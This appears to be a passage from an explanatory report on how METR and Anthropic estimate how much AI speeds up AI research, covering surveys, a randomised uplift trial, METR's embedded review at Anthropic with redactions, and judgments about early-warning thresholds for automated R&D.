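
METR doubts more broadly whether people can judge how much AI helps them at all. In its randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Even a figure that seems clear can have several meanings. Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos, made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward reading, that AI help was worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and judges it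 very unlikely.

A survey takes days or weeks and draws on people who use the model all day, so it can reveal problems that no test covers. If most of the 16 had said that Opus 4.6 could do the job, that would have been a strong warning, but the reassuring answer was much weaker evidence. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. A company that has to decide in February can't wait for the evidence available to a reviewer in May.

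METR also thought the survey asked about the wrong event. AI could carry out all the experiments while people chose the direction, and research might then speed up enormously without any researcher being replaced. A better question would be how much faster people work with the model.

### Measuring how much a model helps

A randomised trial can answer that more reliably than a survey, because it compares what people achieve rather than what they believe. Such trials have become harder to run. METR explained in February 2026 that many programmers now use several agents at once on different tasks, so the time spent on any one task no longer shows how fast the person is working.

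METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different design, published on 30 November. Every participant worked on the same task, which was to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, so

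$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8$$

Because the engineers were assigned models at random, the better engineers couldn't choose the better model. They also all did the same task, so nobody could save the easy work for the AI.

The figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than alone. It also depends on which result is chosen as the endpoint. If the Opus 4.6 group had made nearly all its progress by the fifth hour, it would have been close to the same result by then, and 1.8 would exaggerate the difference. The task also suits AI because a program's running time is easy to measure. The speed-up might be much smaller for choosing what to research.

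Each participant needs only about a working day, but someone has to recruit skilled people, and performance on one task is weak evidence about a whole job. METR labels the study as an unpolished note that has had less review than its main research. A company could run trials like this before a release to learn how much a model helps with tasks the company can specify. These trials couldn't rule out an ability that people need weeks to learn how to elicit.

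### Letting outsiders see inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). By then METR had started to examine the question from the inside.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

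Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

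METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is less than two.

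Access to unreleased models affected whether progress appeared to have accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Results for unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so the finding doesn't seem to result from the team's expectations.

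Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who could see the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models and internal systems, according to Lorica, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

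The terms of such reviews matter as much as the amount of access. For its review of the Opus 4.6 survey that spring, METR had to give Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, but readers who see only published reviews can't tell whether a company has blocked others. If a company can instead redact parts of a review but must disclose that it did, readers at least know where something is missing.

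A review of this kind can support a judgement that no benchmark could. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, based on her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

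METR published that review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models could complete would have roughly doubled in between.
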